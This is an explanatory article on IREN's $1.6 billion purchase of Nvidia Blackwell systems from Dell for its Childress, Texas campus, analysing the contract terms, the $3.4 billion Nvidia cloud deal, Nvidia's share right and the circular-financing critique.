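# IREN's $1.6 billion purchase of Nvidia Blackwell systems from Dell for Childress, Texas

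## The companies, the campus and the deal in outline

In May 2026 IREN Limited, an Australian company that owns data centers and rents out the computers inside them, agreed to buy about $1.6 billion of equipment from the American computer maker Dell. The equipment is built around Blackwell chips, a generation of graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Developers train and run most AI models on GPUs. IREN intends to install the systems in existing halls on its campus at Childress, Texas, and have them working in early 2027. They are meant to serve a single contract, a five-year, $3.4 billion agreement with Nvidia that IREN announced on 7 May 2026. An IREN subsidiary signed the purchase documents with Dell (the Dell agreement) on 19 May, and IREN announced the purchase on 26 May. The price and dates of the purchase come from IREN's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that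 a US-listed company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission after a major event.

### From bitcoin mining to renting out GPUs

Brothers Daniel and William Roberts founded the company as Iris Energy in Sydney in November 2018 to mine bitcoin. Miners run warehouses of specialized computers that compete to add entries to the currency's public ledger and earn coins when they succeed. Electricity is the main running cost, so a miner's job is largely to find cheap power in bulk. The brothers looked for it where renewable generation was plentiful, beginning at Canal Flats in British Columbia. According to *IREN*, a profile in Baxtel's data center directory, the company listed on the Nasdaq in November 2021, raising $232 million, and moved into Texas in 2022. It renamed itself IREN in November 2024 as it turned toward AI.

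Most of that turn happened in 2026. The figures below are in millions of US dollars and come from the annual results that IREN (2026) released on 27 August, except the last row, which is from Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln*. IREN's fiscal year ends on 30 June.

| Period | AI cloud revenue | Bitcoin mining revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2025 | 16.4 | 484.6 |
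| Year to June 2026 | 128.8 | 578.2 |
| Quarter to March 2026 | 33.6 | 111.2 |
| Quarter to June 2026 | 70.5 | 66.7 |
| Quarter to September 2026 | 200 | 28 |

In the latest quarter on record when IREN signed with Dell, mining brought in more than three times as much as AI. Two quarters later, AI brought in about seven times as much as mining. The $1.6 billion order was more than twice IREN's total revenue for the year to June 2026, which was $707 million. But IREN had $2.6 billion in cash at the end of April, according to the trade publication Verdict.

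Mining computers can only mine, and IREN retires them as it converts its sites. That is the main reason it wrote down assets by $638.8 million in the year to June. The land, the buildings and above all the grid connection carry over from the old business. On an investor call in May 2026, Daniel Roberts, now co-chief executive, argued that secured power has value only once a company has turned it into computing that a customer can use (MarketBeat, 2026). He listed what the conversion takes: control of a site, grid work, permits, design, procurement, construction, GPU installation, networking, commissioning, financing and delivery. A working bitcoin mine is already past the first few of these steps, since it has a site, a live grid connection and a building with heavy electrical distribution inside.

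The early steps may also be getting harder for newcomers. The risks IREN listed in its August results include changes to how the Texas grid operator approves large new loads and an audit, ordered by the governor, of every data center still going through that process. These pose less risk to a campus that already draws its power, but they may affect IREN's planned sites elsewhere in Texas.

IREN's management said on the August 2026 results call that a grid connection is worth more with a data center on it, more again with GPUs inside, and more still with customer services on top (transcript, *IREN Limited*). This is a seller's account of its own strategy, but the write-downs and the revenue table show that IREN has acted on it.

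Mining sites are not perfectly suited to AI, however. A mine can switch off for an hour when power is expensive and lose only an hour's coins. An outage is more disruptive for a customer training a model across thousands of linked GPUs, which also need fast networks that mining does not. An investor who sued IREN in New York in October 2024 alleged that Childress lacked the backup power lines and cooling that demanding computing requires, and that management had misled shareholders about it. IREN has since delivered an AI hall at Childress to Microsoft, so the campus can evidently support such work in a new building. The delivery is weaker evidence about the existing halls, where IREN plans to install the Nvidia systems.

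### The Childress campus

Childress is in West Texas. By IREN's description the campus covers 576 acres, which the company owns outright, and has a total capacity of 750 megawatts (MW). It connects to the grid that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs, through substations that IREN also owns, and two physically separate fiber routes link it to the outside world. Data Center Map's *IREN Childress Campus* adds that the site takes its power from a 345-kilovolt transmission line and that operations began in April 2023, with bitcoin mining. (Older descriptions give the area as 420 acres.)

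IREN houses AI computers at Childress in two kinds of building. Horizon 1 to 4 are new buildings with direct-to-chip liquid cooling, in which pipes carry coolant to plates that sit on the processors. In early 2025, IREN first proposed to spend $300–350 million on Horizon 1, which would handle 200 kilowatts in each rack, or cabinet of servers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *IREN plans 75MW liquid-cooled AI data center in Texas*. Microsoft is the customer for all four buildings under a $9.7 billion contract from November 2025. IREN delivered the first in August 2026 and was aiming to deliver the other three by the end of the year. Horizon 5 and 6 are part of the 2027 expansion that IREN outlined in its results release of 7 May.

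The other location is the older air-cooled halls from the mining years, where fans move air across the machines. IREN is converting these halls, and the Dell systems are air-cooled so that they can go there. Verdict reports that the Nvidia contract takes up around 60 MW of existing capacity at Childress.

Air cooling cannot handle the densest racks, so its attraction is speed and cost. IREN was already making this case before the Nvidia contract. In November 2025, according to AllMind AI's *IREN Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, management described a 40,000-GPU expansion in British Columbia as "highly capital-efficient" because it would reuse existing data centers. In February 2026, according to Statementdog's transcript, *IREN Ltd (IREN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, it told investors that hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and AI firms were paying more attention to air-cooled GPUs because they could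 get them sooner. The trade site Converge Digest also interpreted the Dell order as a way to shorten the wait, but its commentary draws on IREN's announcement and so adds little independent support. The reasoning is sound up to a point, because using an existing hall avoids having to build one, but it leaves open how much refitting the hall needs.

### Who sells what to whom

Nvidia designs the GPUs. Dell builds them into complete systems and sells these to IREN along with storage, networking equipment, integration work and warranties. IREN owns, houses and powers the machines and operates them as a cloud. Nvidia then rents the computing from IREN for its own AI and research work.

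The formal buyer is IE US Hardware 4 Inc., a wholly owned subsidiary of IREN, and the seller is Dell Marketing L.P. IREN guarantees what the subsidiary owes. Mirantis supplies the software that manages the cluster and allocates work across it. IREN announced in May that it would buy Mirantis and completed the acquisition in August.

Reuters' *IREN to buy Blackwell systems from Dell for about $1.6 billion* (2026) wrongly described the $3.4 billion cloud contract as one between IREN and Dell. The confusion may have arisen because IREN's release of 26 May named Dell as the seller of the hardware but did not name the cloud customer. Verdict's article on the order points to Nvidia, since it separately described a cloud deal between IREN and Nvidia with the same value, length, site and type of hardware. IREN's management confirmed this on the August call, when it spoke of $700 million of annualized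 revenue from "our NVIDIA cloud contract". The error matters to anyone weighing the risk, because Dell owes IREN equipment in return for $1.6 billion, while Nvidia is to pay the $3.4 billion.

### The vocabulary of the deal

Data center companies report capacity either in gross megawatts, which cover all the power a site draws, including cooling and electrical losses, or in IT megawatts, which cover only the power that reaches the computers. Horizon 1 is 75 MW gross and 50 MW IT, according to Baxtel. Converge Digest divides the 750 MW at Childress into 200 MW for Horizon 1 to 4, 60 MW for the Dell systems and about 200 MW still free, but gives no source for the split, and the parts add up to only about 460 MW. Some of the gap probably comes from mixing the two measures, because 200 MW is the IT figure for the four Horizon buildings and 750 MW is the gross figure for the campus.

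Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. A hall that draws 12 MW to run 10 MW of computers has a PUE of 1.2, and lower is better. Dividing Horizon 1's total capacity by its computing capacity gives 1.5, but these are design limits, which include headroom for hot days and failures, so the building's PUE in daily use may well be lower.

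Commissioning means installing, powering, networking and testing systems until a customer can accept them. It can begin only after the hardware arrives and must finish before IREN earns revenue. IREN tells investors to expect revenue to build up in the months after it delivers a data center, subject to testing and the customer's acceptance. Managed services are cloud computing sold together with the software and staff that run the cluster. Customers can instead rent bare machines and use their own engineers. The Nvidia contract is for managed services, which is why Mirantis is involved.

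Annualized run-rate revenue, or ARR, is the term most open to misunderstanding. IREN calculates it by multiplying the hourly price of its GPUs under contract by the 8,760 hours in a year, then adding a year's worth of storage and other charges. A GPU that rents for a hypothetical $3 an hour would add $26,280 to ARR, even if it had begun running only the day before. ARR is therefore a rate at one moment, and IREN cautions that the revenue in its accounts "may be materially lower". EconoTimes' *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026) expands the letters as "annual recurring revenue", a different measure common among software companies. In May IREN expected the Nvidia contract to lift its ARR from $3.7 billion to $4.4 billion.

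### How firm the evidence is

Almost all public information about the purchase comes from IREN, but IREN does not vouch for all of it equally. The agreement binds Dell to supply the systems and IREN to pay for them. Investors first learned of its terms from a short summary in IREN's 8-K, and the company is legally answerable for that summary because it is part of a formal filing. IREN made the summary subject to the full text of the agreement, which it undertook to file with its annual report.

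IREN "furnished" the press release attached to the same document rather than "filing" it, which under US securities law spares the company one form of liability for false statements, although the general rules against fraud still apply. The early-2027 start date and the $4.4 billion ARR figure appear in this release but not in the summary of the agreement. IREN labels both as forward-looking and adds in a footnote that the ARR figure is "not fully contracted". The start date is therefore less firm than the price, even though both were published in the same document on the same day.

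Reported revenue is more certain than any forecast, but it covers only past periods, and the Nvidia contract will add nothing to it until the systems are running. IREN had a backlog of $20.3 billion in November 2026, according to EconoTimes. This is revenue under signed contracts that IREN had yet to earn, and it still depends on IREN delivering.

Apart from IREN's own statements, the evidence is indirect. IREN disclosed the price of the Dell order but not the number of GPUs, so the size of the cluster has to be estimated from the price, the available power and the hardware specifications. These estimates bind nobody, though physical limits narrow their range. The completion dates of IREN's earlier projects are known, but those projects involved other buildings and often other equipment. The loans and customer contracts that IREN signed later in 2026 are binding, and their interest rates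 and advance payments show what terms lenders and customers would accept with their own money at stake. They are relevant to the Dell purchase only to the extent that the deals are similar.

Company targets are the least binding of all. In early 2025, before Microsoft had signed for Horizon 1, IREN planned to complete the building in the second half of that year. It delivered the building to Microsoft in August 2026.

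## What the Dell agreement commits IREN to

The payments to Dell are a legal obligation, while the early-2027 start date is a target. The subsidiary IE US Hardware 4 signed what IREN calls "purchase documentation" on 19 May, which suggests several linked documents. IREN announced the deal a week later, on the last day allowed. US companies have four business days to report a material agreement, and a weekend and Memorial Day fell in between.

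According to IREN's summary of the agreement, Dell will supply GPUs and "ancillary products and services", and IREN's subsidiary will pay about $1.6 billion in installments, each due within 30 days of a tranche (a batch of the equipment) shipping. The price covers GPUs, servers, storage, networking, ancillary equipment, integration services and warranties. Because that is most of the hardware in a working cluster, dividing $1.6 billion by the number of GPUs gives a figure well above the price of the chips alone. IREN will have to pay separately for the building work, electricity and operating staff it also needs to serve Nvidia.

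### Paying before earning

IREN must pay for each tranche within 30 days of shipment, whether or not the systems have arrived or work. This is easier on IREN's cash than a deposit would be, because Dell in effect lends IREN the price of each tranche for up to a month. Reuters reported that payment follows delivery, which slightly overstates how long IREN has, since the 30 days include the trip to West Texas.

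Each tranche goes through the same steps. Dell ships it, a carrier brings it to Childress, and technicians install the racks and connect them to power and to the network. At about this point the bill falls due. IREN then has to finish commissioning, provide the service and send an invoice of its own before any revenue from that tranche reaches its bank account. (A customer can also pay in advance, which changes the cash position but not the debt to Dell.)

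IREN's summary doesn't give the number of tranches or their dates. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are four tranches of $400 million, Dell ships one a month, and each takes three months from shipping to acceptance. The running totals, in millions of dollars, would be as follows.

| Months after first shipment | Value shipped | Paid to Dell | Value of equipment in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
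| 1 | 800 | 400 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 800 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

IREN would have paid $1.2 billion by the time the first tranche began to generate revenue, and the rest a month later. The Nvidia contract averages about $57 million a month ($3.4 billion over 60 months), so each quarter of the cluster would bring in about $14 million a month. By month 6, when the last tranche entered service, IREN would have spent $1.6 billion and received roughly $85 million in revenue. Loans can cover the gap, and IREN said in May that it was arranging GPU financing for this order.

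A delay at Childress would cost IREN more than an equally long delay in Dell's shipments. If Dell ships late, IREN earns revenue later but also pays later. If the machines arrive on time but the hall is not ready, or a network fault holds up testing, only the revenue is delayed. With the whole cluster idle, that would postpone about $57 million of revenue a month, while IREN owned equipment that was losing value and perhaps paid interest on the money it had borrowed to buy it. The payment terms therefore give IREN a strong reason to finish the halls before the first shipment arrives.

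### The parent's guarantee

The buyer is IE US Hardware 4, a subsidiary of IREN Limited. Normally a seller can pursue only the company that signed the contract, but IREN Limited agreed to guarantee the subsidiary's obligations unconditionally. If the subsidiary does not pay, Dell can pursue the parent and all its assets.

A supplier has some reason to ask for this. IREN's *Form 10-Q*, the quarterly report it filed in February 2026, lists among the company's risks the settlement of proceedings over a default on earlier equipment financing. Dell will also deliver hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of hardware at a time on 30 days' credit.

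In IREN's summary of the agreement, payment depends on shipping, and there is no mention of whether Nvidia has accepted the cluster or still wants it. If the Nvidia contract fell through, IREN would presumably still owe Dell the full price and have to find another customer for the machines. This is another reason the Reuters error about the customer matters. If Dell were both supplier and customer, IREN might be able to offset its hardware bill against what Dell owed for computing. With Nvidia as the customer, IREN cannot do this, and trouble with one company does not release it from its obligations to the other.

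### Cancellation, delivery dates, price and title

IREN's summary omits most of the detailed terms. It describes the termination rights only as customary and gives no delivery dates or rule for changing the price. The promised full text may resemble the contract for an earlier order, which a sister company, IE US Hardware 3 Inc., signed with Dell on 2 November 2025. IREN published that contract with its February quarterly report, after redacting the price, the number of racks and every delivery date. Dell's global chief credit officer signed for the seller, which fits a deal in which Dell delivers the goods before it is paid.

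The November contract has three main parts: a purchase agreement that adapts Dell's standard terms, a purchase order, and a supplement called the "Non-Cancellable Non-Returnable" agreement. As the supplement's title indicates, IREN could not cancel the order or return the machines just because its plans had changed. This is compatible with the "customary" termination rights in the May summary. Commercial contracts usually let one side terminate if the other commits a serious breach or becomes insolvent, and an order can still be non-cancellable in all other circumstances.

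IREN could ask for different products in the last two of the four delivery phases if it gave at least four months' notice and supply was sufficient. Dell had to agree to cancel that part of the order, and IREN had to replace it with a new order worth at least as much. Dell's original delivery commitments would not apply to the replacement equipment, so IREN might have to wait longer for it.

Dell promised to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to ship each phase by a final date, so it could ship late without breaking this promise. The agreement also excused late shipment for reasons including force majeure (events such as natural disasters), industry-wide component shortages, delays that IREN caused and late payment by IREN. If a phase was late by more than a set number of business days, which is redacted, Dell had to notify IREN in writing and state whether one of these reasons was the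 cause. Because nearby lines are also redacted, it is unclear whether Dell would have owed compensation.

The contract capped most of what IREN could recover from Dell at a redacted figure. The same cap applied to IREN's liability to Dell, but not to its obligation to pay the full price of the goods.

The November contract is a weaker guide to price than to the other terms, because the market has moved since. It has a clause on reducing the cost of the last two phases, with the conditions redacted. In the risks attached to its annual results in August 2026, however, IREN warned that suppliers may raise prices on orders it has already placed, that some supplier contracts have provisions for passing on costs, and that it cannot always recover the increase from customers. The equivalent list in the February report mentions rising equipment costs in general but not increases on existing orders.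 IREN did not name the suppliers, so the warning may not concern Dell. If it does, a 5% increase would add $80 million, and whether Nvidia shared any of it would depend on the customer contract.

The November contract incorporates and amends Dell's standard conditions, the *Commercial Terms of Sale*. In a 2024 version of those terms, ownership and the risk of loss pass to the buyer on delivery, and delivery dates are only "indicative". The buyer has 21 days from the invoice to report anything missing, wrong or damaged, and must make sure that the installation site meets the product's specifications. If the 2026 agreement keeps these rules, IREN may own a tranche for some weeks before paying for it, which would help it borrow, since a lender wants security over machines that the borrower owns. IREN would also be responsible for making sure that the old mining halls are suitable for the systems.

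In the November papers, warranty cover for the fourth and fifth years was optional and would drop out of the order unless IREN chose it by a deadline. The May price includes "warranties" of unstated length. If those warranties run for only three years, IREN will bear the cost of failures in the last two years of its five-year Nvidia contract, when the hardware is oldest.

The earlier agreement's cancellation rule and soft delivery promise probably carry over to the May agreement, but its specific numbers and dates do not. The seller and the campus are the same, the buyers are sister companies, and the payment terms are nearly identical, so Dell is unlikely to have dropped its basic protections within seven months.

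### The earlier Dell orders

The November order was for the Microsoft contract and cost about $5.8 billion, more than three and a half times as much as the order for Nvidia. The table compares the two orders.

| | November 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | IE US Hardware 3 Inc. | IE US Hardware 4 Inc. |
| Equipment | Racks of GB300, a liquid-cooled Blackwell system | Air-cooled Blackwell systems |
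| Price | $5.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Customer contract | Microsoft, $9.7 billion | Nvidia, $3.4 billion |
| Payment due | 30 days after shipping or invoice, whichever is later | Within 30 days of each tranche shipping |
| Delivery | Four phases, dates redacted | Tranches, with no number or dates in the summary |

Dell's equipment costs about 60 cents for each dollar of revenue from the Microsoft contract and about 47 cents for each dollar from the Nvidia contract. On that measure the Nvidia deal looks better for IREN, and reusing existing halls should help further. The comparison is a weak guide to profit, though, because IREN must also use the Nvidia revenue to pay for the software and staff that a managed service requires.

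IREN signed further agreements with Dell in March 2026. OpenCapital's *Capital expenditure commitments*, a data page that tracks the spending IREN has promised but not yet made, lists totals of $369 million in June 2025, $1.08 billion in September, $8.79 billion in December and $11.9 billion in March 2026. The largest increase, $7.7 billion, came in the quarter of the Microsoft order, and the next largest, $3.1 billion, came in the quarter of the March agreements. Both increases include purchases from other companies, so the price of the March agreements can't be worked out from them.

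The May order would raise the March total by about 13%. IREN had enough cash at the end of April to cover the order by itself. But IREN, as the parent company, had also committed several times that amount elsewhere, so the value of the guarantee Dell holds depends on IREN's ability to meet all of its commitments as they fall due.

### From obligation to delivery

The 8-K is strong evidence of what IREN has to pay Dell, but much weaker evidence that the equipment will reach Childress in time. Even an unredacted contract would not establish on-time delivery if Dell promised only to make reasonable efforts.

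The Microsoft contract, which IREN published in the same quarterly report as the November order, requires IREN to give Microsoft a credit for each day that hardware is late. If the delay goes on too long, Microsoft can terminate the affected part of the service and recover what it paid upfront for that part. IREN gets more time if Nvidia fails to deliver GPUs into its supply chain as expected, provided IREN can document that it had contracted for enough of them early enough. A signed hardware order therefore helps IREN prove that a delay was not its fault.

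The protection may be incomplete because Dell's excuses include an industry-wide shortage of any component, whereas IREN's supply excuse with Microsoft refers specifically to Nvidia's GPUs. A shortage of memory or network parts might leave IREN owing credits to Microsoft with no claim against Dell, unless the shortage counted as force majeure. The Nvidia contract could expose IREN to the same mismatch, depending on how its delay terms cover parts that Nvidia does not make.

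Only later events can show whether Dell has delivered the systems. IREN pays Dell after each shipment, so each tranche should appear in IREN's accounts as new equipment and, within about a month, as cash spent. However, quarterly accounts combine Dell's bills with those of other suppliers. Revenue from Nvidia would be clearer evidence, because it requires the machines to have arrived, passed their tests and entered service.

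## The Nvidia contract and Nvidia's three roles

Nvidia makes the chips in the Dell systems, will rent the finished cluster under a cloud contract, and holds a right to buy IREN shares. The contract and the right to buy shares became public on 7 May 2026. Critics of AI finance object to such combinations because a supplier that also pays its customers can create demand for its own products.

### What Nvidia is renting

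IREN is to supply Nvidia with Blackwell computing for five years for a total of about $3.4 billion, or roughly $0.7 billion a year. Daniel Roberts told investors on the May call that the cluster would support Nvidia's "own internal workloads", according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *IREN Q3 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). IREN's plan for 2027 includes converting 250 MW of air-cooled halls at Childress, and the cluster's 60 MW will fill about a quarter of that capacity. Its 2026 plan includes another 50 MW, which it was already refitting in May.

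Because this is a managed service, IREN must run the cluster as well as house it. Mirantis, the software company that IREN acquired, brought about 650 staff and the k0rdent AI platform, which manages physical servers, virtual machines and Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers. Roberts said Mirantis would play "a central role" in supporting the Nvidia contract. IREN earned most of its money from mining until the middle of 2026, so the acquisition gave it experience that it had little time to build itself. Mirantis had also been a founding software partner in an Nvidia program for AI clouds, which may help IREN satisfy Nvidia's engineers.

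The figure for the contract's value comes from IREN's statements. Nvidia (2026) and IREN did not mention the cloud contract in their joint announcement of the partnership. IREN has not disclosed when the service starts, whether Nvidia pays anything in advance, what IREN owes if it delivers late, or when either side may terminate.

The effect of a delay on IREN's revenue depends on when the contract's five years begin. If they begin when Nvidia accepts the cluster, a three-month delay moves the revenue back by three months, but IREN still earns all of it. If they begin on a fixed calendar date, IREN could permanently lose about $170 million in revenue from the same delay.

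A prepayment from Nvidia would reduce how much IREN has to borrow. In August 2026, IREN told investors that recent customers were prepaying 45–55% of the cost of their GPUs. The same share of the $1.6 billion Dell purchase would be $720 million to $880 million. But those customers signed after Nvidia did, and nothing public indicates that Nvidia accepted similar terms.

If IREN delivers late, Nvidia may have rights to credits and cancellation like those in the Microsoft contract. Microsoft gives IREN extra time when Nvidia's GPUs arrive late. In this contract, Nvidia would be both the customer and the cause of such a delay, so a sensible agreement would stop it from penalizing IREN. IREN probably bears at least some of the risk of delays caused by Dell or by the refitting of the halls.

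### Why a chipmaker would rent its own chips

Nvidia could supply itself with GPUs at cost, but IREN also provides a powered hall, a grid connection and people to run the machines. TeckNexus' *NVIDIA and IREN Partner to Deploy 5 GW of AI Infrastructure* interprets the deal as a purchase of access to scarce resources that Nvidia would otherwise have to develop from scratch. The halls at Childress already exist, while a new site could take years.

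Nvidia's contract is worth $1.8 billion more than IREN's bill from Dell, and electricity accounts for little of the difference. At a hypothetical $50 per megawatt-hour, running 60 MW constantly for five years would cost about $131 million. The rest has to cover refitting, staff, software, interest and IREN's profit.

But the premium is smaller than it looks if Nvidia can sell every GPU it makes. Keeping a GPU for its own researchers would then mean giving up the price a customer would have paid, which is far more than the GPU cost to make. Nvidia would also have to find and equip a building. Renting spreads the expense over five years and leaves IREN with machines that may be worth little at the end.

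Nvidia also has a commercial reason to help companies like IREN grow. The largest cloud companies are designing their own AI chips and may buy fewer of Nvidia's, as TeckNexus points out. IREN is one of several newer companies, often called neoclouds, that specialize in renting out GPUs, mostly Nvidia's. Nvidia made similar deals with two other neoclouds, CoreWeave in January 2026 and Nebius in March 2026. Each deal combined an investment of about $2 billion with a cloud services agreement.

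Nvidia probably needs the computing, and it probably also wants IREN to succeed as a buyer of its chips. IREN's public statements don't show how much each motive counted. The difference matters to IREN because a customer that needs the machines for its own research is more likely to renew than one that signed mainly to support a company that buys its chips.

### The partnership and the right to buy shares

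Under the partnership, the two companies "intend to support" up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centers built to an Nvidia reference design called DSX, with no minimum purchase by either side. Five gigawatts is also all the power that IREN said it had secured worldwide, so the figure is the most that IREN could build. The companies expect to concentrate on Sweetwater, a 2 GW campus elsewhere in Texas. The 60 MW at Childress is about 1% of the 5 GW.

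IREN also gave Nvidia a five-year right to buy up to 30 million IREN shares at $70 each, subject to regulatory and other conditions. If Nvidia bought all the shares, it would pay IREN $2.1 billion. The right works like a call option, so Nvidia has no obligation to buy.

The right vests, or becomes usable, as IREN deploys Nvidia GPUs across its campuses. It vests fully only at 600,000 GPUs, four times the 150,000 that IREN was aiming for by the end of 2026. IREN has not published the steps in between. If vesting were strictly proportional, each GPU deployed would let Nvidia buy 50 shares, so 10,000 GPUs would let it invest $35 million.

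Roberts presented the arrangement to investors as a commitment, saying that "NVIDIA's capital is directly tied to execution" and that Nvidia was "a partner who wins as we deliver". Vesting depends on execution, but whether any money arrives also depends on the share price, because Nvidia would normally have no reason to pay $70 for a share it could buy for less on the stock market.

| Date in 2026 | IREN share price | Market value of 30 million shares | Rise needed to reach $70 |
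|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May, close | $52.71 | $1.58 billion | 33% |
| 5 November, close | $18.03 | $541 million | 288% |
| 20 November, during trading | $12.14 | $364 million | 477% |
| 27 November, before trading | $14.05 | $422 million | 398% |

The two late-November prices come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *IREN Drops 13.4% as a Sector-Wide Selloff Hits AI Infrastructure Stocks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *IREN Stock Gains About 9% to $14.05 Before Friday Trading* (2026). At the 5 November close, Nvidia would have paid $2.1 billion to use the whole right and received shares worth about a quarter of that. Nvidia might still do so to get cash to IREN, since buying existing shares on the market would give IREN nothing, but this would be more a rescue than an investment. The right lasts until about May 2031, so it may yet become valuable. IREN has to pay for the Dell order long before then, so the $2.1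 billion is best left out of the calculation for that order.

### The circular-financing argument

Critics describe a loop in which a supplier invests in a customer, guarantees its obligations or promises to buy its services, and the customer uses that support to raise money and buy more of the supplier's products. The supplier's sales and share price rise, so it can afford to support more customers. Outsiders may then mistake the sales for evidence of independent demand, even though part of the money came from the supplier. If demand for AI computing is lower than expected, the supplier's sales and the value of its investments fall at the same time.

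In *Nvidia, CoreWeave, and Nebius*, Beth Kindig's investment research firm, IO Fund, regards the circular structures that neoclouds use to pay for growth as a red flag. These newer Nvidia customers have growing sales and large backlogs, but they lack the cash and cash flow of the biggest technology companies.

In October 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compared Nvidia to a central bank that backstops both its customers and demand for its chips. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post, breaks down the total. Nvidia might have to pay up to $164.5 billion under guarantees and other commitments, including promises to pay landlords if tenants default and to buy computing capacity. It had directly invested, or agreed to invest, a little over $7 billion, about 4% of the total. These investments matter more than their size suggests because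 lenders rarely finance the full price of GPUs, and Nvidia's money helps cover the rest.

The Wall Street Journal article *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026) counted at least 293 Nvidia deals since 2023. At the end of September, Nvidia held more than $48 billion of shares in eight listed companies, mostly partners that buy its products. Investors and analysts who use the phrase "circular financing" worry that trouble at one of these companies could spread to the others.

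In September, *NVIDIA, A Little Bit of Money In* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared IREN's deal with those at CoreWeave and Nebius, which both received cash from Nvidia. According to Greg Collins, who writes about AI finance from company filings, IREN received no cash for the share right and added the right's value to the recorded cost of its machines. If so, IREN in effect treated the right as part of the hardware's price, and value passed from the customer to the supplier, the opposite of the subsidy that critics usually describe. Someone looking only at the $1.6 billion invoice would miss this tie between IREN and Nvidia.

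Nvidia's replies have been fairly general. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, called demand for neoclouds "off the charts" in October, according to Dina's *Huang* (2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web. Colette Kress, who was interim chief executive until Nvidia reinstated Huang, told investors on 17 November that Nvidia was proud of supporting the industry and would stay disciplined about future deals. Uberti and colleagues reported that she also said the company had "a lot of work" to do in judging whether such investments were the right ones. These replies address demand and prudence, but not the critics' question of how much of that demand Nvidia itself pays for.

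IREN has responded that it has more demand than it can serve. Roberts said in May that all its operating capacity was under contract and that demand was "highly unlikely to be the constraint". He also cited $3.1 billion of ARR under contract, but about $0.7 billion of that, or 23%, was the Nvidia contract. That contract should be excluded here, which leaves about $2.4 billion, most of it from Microsoft. Later sales support Roberts better. By August IREN had largely sold out its 2026 capacity, and customers who prepay half the cost of the GPUs presumably want the computing.

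### Following the cash

The table traces the payments around the Childress cluster.

| Payer | Recipient | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell | Nvidia | An undisclosed part of the $1.6 billion, for chips and other parts | Undisclosed |
| Lenders | IREN | Undisclosed; IREN was arranging loans in May | Probably around the time of purchase |
| IREN | Dell | About $1.6 billion | Within 30 days of each shipment |
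| Nvidia | IREN | About $3.4 billion | Over five years of service, with any prepayment undisclosed |
| IREN | Lenders | Loan repayments and interest | Mostly while Nvidia is paying |
| Nvidia | IREN | Up to $2.1 billion, for shares | Only if Nvidia uses its right, by about May 2031 |

The payments go in a circle, from Nvidia to IREN to Dell and back to Nvidia. IREN ordered these systems because Nvidia agreed to rent them, so Nvidia's sale of the chips is not evidence of demand from anyone else.

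The amounts do not fit a scheme to manufacture profit, though. Even if Dell passed all $1.6 billion to Nvidia, Nvidia would pay IREN $1.8 billion more than it got back. Dell keeps some of the money and spends some on parts from other suppliers, so the gap is wider. Nvidia gains only if the computing, or IREN's later purchases, are worth more to it than that gap.

A supplier could also hide a subsidy to a customer by paying it too much rent. US accounting rules partly address this by requiring a company that pays a customer more than fair value for a service to deduct the excess from its reported sales. The price Nvidia pays gives little cause for suspicion. IREN's August figures for recent contracts show other customers paying considerably more per megawatt, although they signed later, after prices had risen, and for shorter terms.

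The critics have a better case on timing. Suppose $1.1 billion of Dell's bill goes to Nvidia for parts. Nvidia would record that as sales around the time it supplied them, but it would record the rent as a cost of about $0.7 billion a year for five years. In the first year, the arrangement could add more to Nvidia's sales than to its costs, even though Nvidia would pay far more than it received over the full term. If Nvidia had built the cluster for itself, it would have had no sale to record. One contract of this size hardly affects Nvidia's results, as $3.4 billion is about 2% of the commitments that The Information counted, but many such contracts could make growth look stronger than outside demand alone would.

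IREN has to pay Dell from its own cash, loans or a prepayment from Nvidia, whereas CoreWeave could spend Nvidia's $2 billion on GPUs. Nvidia's main contribution to IREN's financing is its promise to pay rent, which lenders can treat as a source of repayment. IREN owns the Childress campus, so there are no payments to a landlord for Nvidia to guarantee.

On the public evidence, the deal's demand is circular, but its funding is much less so. An undisclosed prepayment large enough to cover most of Dell's bill would make the funding more circular.

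### Who loses if demand falls

If the market for AI computing weakens and Nvidia keeps paying, Nvidia would bear most of the loss. It would be renting at a 2026 price when cheaper computing was available, and its chip sales would probably be falling too. IREN would be protected until the contract ended, but would then own five-year-old GPUs in a poor market.

IREN's position is much worse if Nvidia can leave early. At about $57 million a month, Nvidia's rent takes 28 months to equal Dell's bill, not counting what IREN spends on electricity, staff and interest. Suppose Nvidia left after two years and IREN rented the machines to others at half the price for the remaining three. IREN would already have paid Dell in full, and would receive about $2.4 billion in total rent, a billion less than under the full contract.

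Dell's exposure is brief because its risk on this order ends once IREN has paid for the last shipment. After that, a fall in demand would reduce only Dell's future orders.

Lenders would be exposed for longer. For IREN's loans on the Microsoft hardware, the subsidiary that borrowed the money pledged its GPUs, its other assets and the cash from the Microsoft contract, and IREN pledged its shares in the subsidiary. Each quarter the subsidiary must also have at least $1.05 of available cash for every $1 of debt payments due (a debt service coverage ratio of 1.05). At that minimum, a fall in cash of more than about 5% would leave it unable to cover its debt payments in full. IREN can put in more money to fix a breach. If lenders to the Nvidia project take similar security, they will depend on one customer's payments and on the GPUs, and a slump that threatened those payments would also lower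 the GPUs' resale value. IREN's shareholders would normally take losses before the lenders did.

Nvidia would keep what it had earned from the chips. It paid no cash for the right to buy IREN shares, so it would lose none on that right, and it could still profit if the shares rose above $70. Nvidia has more at risk at CoreWeave, where it owns about 10% of the company and loses money when the share price falls.

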